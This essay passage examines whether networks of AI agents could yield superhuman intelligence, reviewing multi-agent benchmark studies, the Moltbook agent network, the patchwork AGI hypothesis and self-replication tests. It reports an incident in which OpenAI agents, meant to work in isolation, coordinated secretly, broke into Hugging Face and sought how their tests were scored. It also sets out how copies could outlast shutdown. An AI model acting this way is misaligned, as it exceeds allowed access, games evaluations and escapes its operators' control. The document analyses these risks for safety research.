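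The forecasters are also predicting different events. An AI could automate months-long projects and still lack the judgement of the best human researcher. Even a superhuman researcher would start an intelligence explosion only if its work advanced research faster than further progress became harder. The AI Futures Project's condition about a deliberate slowdown may also matter, though the pauses of 2026 were short. By mid-November, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

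## What AI agents on networks have done

Vinge suggested that a network might "wake up", and the global brain theorists and Evans and colleagues also expect superhuman intelligence to come from many connected minds. AI agents now work together on real networks, so researchers can test parts of this idea. For the idea to hold, connected agents would have to achieve more than the best of them could alone, and they would have to organise themselves, because nobody could direct billions of them. The network would also have to survive outside its operators' reach if nobody is to be able to switch it off.

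### One agent or many on the same budget

A group of agents usually uses more computing power than a single agent, so it may do better simply because it gets more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with an earlier study of 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. On average, one agent answered 67.0% of the questions correctly, and five agents that debated reached 71.5%. A majority vote on the answers the five agents gave before reading one another's reached 74.7%, so the debate used more computing power than the vote and gave a worse result.

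The same paper audits nine studies and finds that groups of agents were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single agent that also got several attempts or a similar budget. Groups beat a single quick attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the single agent could try repeatedly.

Discussion can reduce accuracy because agents persuade each other in both directions. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. If a share p of the agents is right, the expected change in one round is

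(1 − p) × 0.3 − p × 0.1.

A group that starts 60% right improves to 66%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Both move towards 75%, which is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1). Discussion therefore helps weak groups and harms strong ones, unless right answers are much more persuasive than wrong ones.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a more general argument for using one agent. An agent bases its messages on what it has read, so they can't contain more information about the correct answer than the original material. An ideal reader of the full material would therefore do at least as well as one who saw only the messages. In tests on questions that require combining several facts, a single agent matched or beat every type of group at all but the smallest budget, which was too small for useful reasoning. However, real models overlook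 things in long or cluttered texts, and a group that divides up or filters the material can then catch up.

The task affects the results at least as much as the budget does. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of group in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, giving single agents and groups the same total number of steps.

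| Task | Groups' results relative to one agent, from the worst type of group to the best |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, the agents could search news and company filings in parallel. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. In a group, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third made the wall. Their messages to each other used up a budget that a single agent could have used for the task.

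Groups also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, which fits the arithmetic of discussion above. But the statistical model behind that threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and the researchers used only 20 tasks each for two of the six benchmarks.

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, used a small model to compare a team of planner, executor and critic with a single agent. Both had the same budget for improving their instructions. The team then completed 76.9% of simulated household tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team used 1.8 times as many model calls per task.

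### Ten teams of ten

The best evidence for groups of agents comes from long tasks on which a program can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 such tasks, including making chip software faster and writing formal proofs. Team members shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

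On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52.1 on average, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. A team also beat the best of ten separate agents on seven of the other tasks. On the first task, doubling a single agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average score by 0.7 points, while two agents working together for six hours scored 5.4 points higher than one agent did in that time.

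On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30% on these tasks. They also beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the full set of 12 tasks. Agents quickly copied a teammate's best solution, so a large team tended to settle on one approach, while ten teams could try ten different ones.

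A formula for the best of N attempts explains why it helps to combine teamwork with repetition:

expected best score = μ + σ × a(N),

where μ is the average score of an attempt, σ is the standard deviation, and a(N) depends on the number of attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, a(N) is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase therefore adds less than the last. Teamwork raises μ, and running several teams still gives some of the benefit of repetition. One huge team gets none of that benefit, because it counts as a single attempt.

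The finding about huge teams is tentative. Wang and colleagues ran each larger team size only one to five times, and the forum's index showed members of the largest teams only new and unread posts, which may have put them at a disadvantage. If the finding holds up, it would count against the expectation that intelligence grows as more minds connect, because the best arrangement kept most of the agents apart.

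Without a program to score the answers, a group has to decide whom to believe. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their best member. This standard is demanding because a different model can be the expert on each question. But the teams fell short even when they were told who the expert was, whereas human teams usually match an expert they know about. The models tended to compromise between expert and non-expert opinions, and larger teams did so more. Compromising also protected the teams when one member tried to sabotage the result.

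A group of connected agents can outperform its best member, but mainly when the work can be split into parts or when something outside the group can identify a good answer.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and let them interact without a common task. Within weeks, Moltbook claimed on its homepage to have more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). By those figures, well over a million accounts had never written a post.

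A small minority accounted for much of the activity and attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes.

It is hard to tell how much of this the agents did by themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop. But in early February the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, and that people could pose as agents and post.

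*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw, the software that runs many of these agents, wakes them on a schedule, so an agent acting alone should post fairly regularly. By this test, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% at the peak before a temporary shutdown to 47.9% just after the restart. Four of six viral topics started with accounts that showed signs of human involvement. Irregular timing does not prove that a human was behind a post, because an agent might also post whenever its owner gives it an unrelated job.

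Some agents probably acted without a person writing their posts. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) studied 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first 12 days and identified three agents whose activity she considers incompatible with human control. These three cases don't show how common such agents were.

The agents also interacted much less than the totals suggest. When one commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated, and *The Moltbook Illusion* reports a reciprocity rate 23 times lower than in human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) says the site may be largely "a thin simulacrum of human online behavior", though it allows that social behaviour among agents may take other forms. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that millions of agents will form a working society if connected.

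### Coordination that nobody ordered

Agents with a common task organise themselves more readily. Within the first hour, members of Wang and colleagues' teams began to label their reports with tags such as WIN and FAIL. On one task, after one agent announced an experiment before running it, 88% of its teammates started doing the same. The researchers had provided the forum and the goal, but nobody had told the agents to adopt these habits.

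The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is more serious because the operators had not intended the agents to communicate at all. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR investigated the incident and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the tests were scored.

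This is strong evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate without being told to. It is less informative about a society of agents with different owners and conflicting aims, because these agents all worked for one company on similar tests and had a reason to cooperate that most Moltbook accounts lacked.

### Surviving beyond the operators' reach

On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers and then moved to contain them. The delay shows that an operator can lose track of its agents for a while. To persist, an AI system would have to keep running on computers its operator doesn't control. Chan and colleagues mention this only as a future possibility.

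The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether AI systems have the abilities needed to replicate themselves. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, cover obtaining money, computing power and a model's parameters, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 types of task when given ten attempts at each, but on only nine in their hardest versions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to over 60% for two newer models.

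The institute thought that an attempt by these models to spread across the internet was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously. Its tests were in controlled environments and mostly covered the steps separately. If four steps each succeed 60% of the time and the results are independent, the whole sequence succeeds only 13% of the time. But these results are from 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so the institute's judgement about real conditions may no longer apply.

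Even a complete success would not guarantee survival. A population of copies grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody shuts it down. If a copy needs 20 days to make another and defenders find copies after ten days on average, each leaves about half a successor and the population dies out. If defenders take 40 days, each leaves about two and the population grows. A large model would also need powerful chips, whose owners are likely to notice the missing capacity or the bill. Smaller open models can run on ordinary computers, but they would probably be worse at avoiding removal because they are less capable.

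### General intelligence as a patchwork

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. They call this the patchwork hypothesis. In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent receives the request and passes parts of the work to the others. A second finds the company's filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them with code.

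The main reason given is economic. A single model that can do everything may be too expensive for most jobs, so businesses have an incentive to build cheaper, specialized models and send each task to a suitable one. Common standards would make it easier for agents to find and use each other's services. As more skills became available this way, the network could cover most of what people can do, without anyone having planned such a system.

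Kim and colleagues' results for financial analysis support the idea that dividing this kind of work can help. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. A team with a strong lead agent and cheap agents that only explored and planned achieved 47.5% of the improvement of an all-strong team for 13.9% of its extra cost. But when the cheap agents wrote the code, the team did worse than the strong agent alone. These agents were also general models of different strengths from one developer, not narrow specialists, and the cheap ones relied on a strong model to lead them.

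The hypothesis also requires the agents in a network to recognise which of them is right, and Pappu and colleagues' teams were poor at using an expert's knowledge even when they knew who the expert was. A market might do better than a discussion, because customers could stop paying agents that performed badly. Companies also keep training single models to do more kinds of work, so one of these models may become generally intelligent before any patchwork of agents does.

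If the hypothesis is right, safety tests that examine one model at a time could miss the point at which a group becomes dangerous. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem in existing tests, because their teams of agents also scored higher than single agents on a cybersecurity task. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade in controlled markets that record transactions, track agents' reputations and limit their access to the outside world.

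### Coordination is not self-improvement

A group can outperform its individual members on a problem without improving its general ability to solve problems. Wang and colleagues' agents improved their solutions over 12 hours, but the model's parameters stayed the same, and the next team started with no more ability than the last. The agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated their work, but the published accounts don't describe them training a better successor.

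Agents can also learn without changing their parameters, by editing the files that store their memory and instructions. Lewis describes Moltbook agents that borrowed a method from Islamic scholarship, in which scholars judge a saying by the chain of people who passed it on. The agents used such chains to decide which shared software and stored memories to trust. If other agents adopted a useful method like this, the network could retain it after its inventor stopped running. But a few case studies can't establish whether the method worked or whether the network became more capable. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 75.4% of the agents it had first classed as autonomous later disappeared from its data, which would make it harder for the network to build up knowledge.

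To show that a network improves itself, researchers would have to keep the models, computing power and human help constant and find that the network still got better at new tasks over time. To show runaway improvement, they would also have to find that each improvement made the next one come sooner. No published evidence shows either kind of improvement in agents on the open internet.

The closest existing process to an intelligence explosion is inside AI companies, where thousands of agents help develop the models that will replace them. These agents run in the companies' own data centres, and people still buy the chips, approve the large training runs and choose which model the agents will use next.
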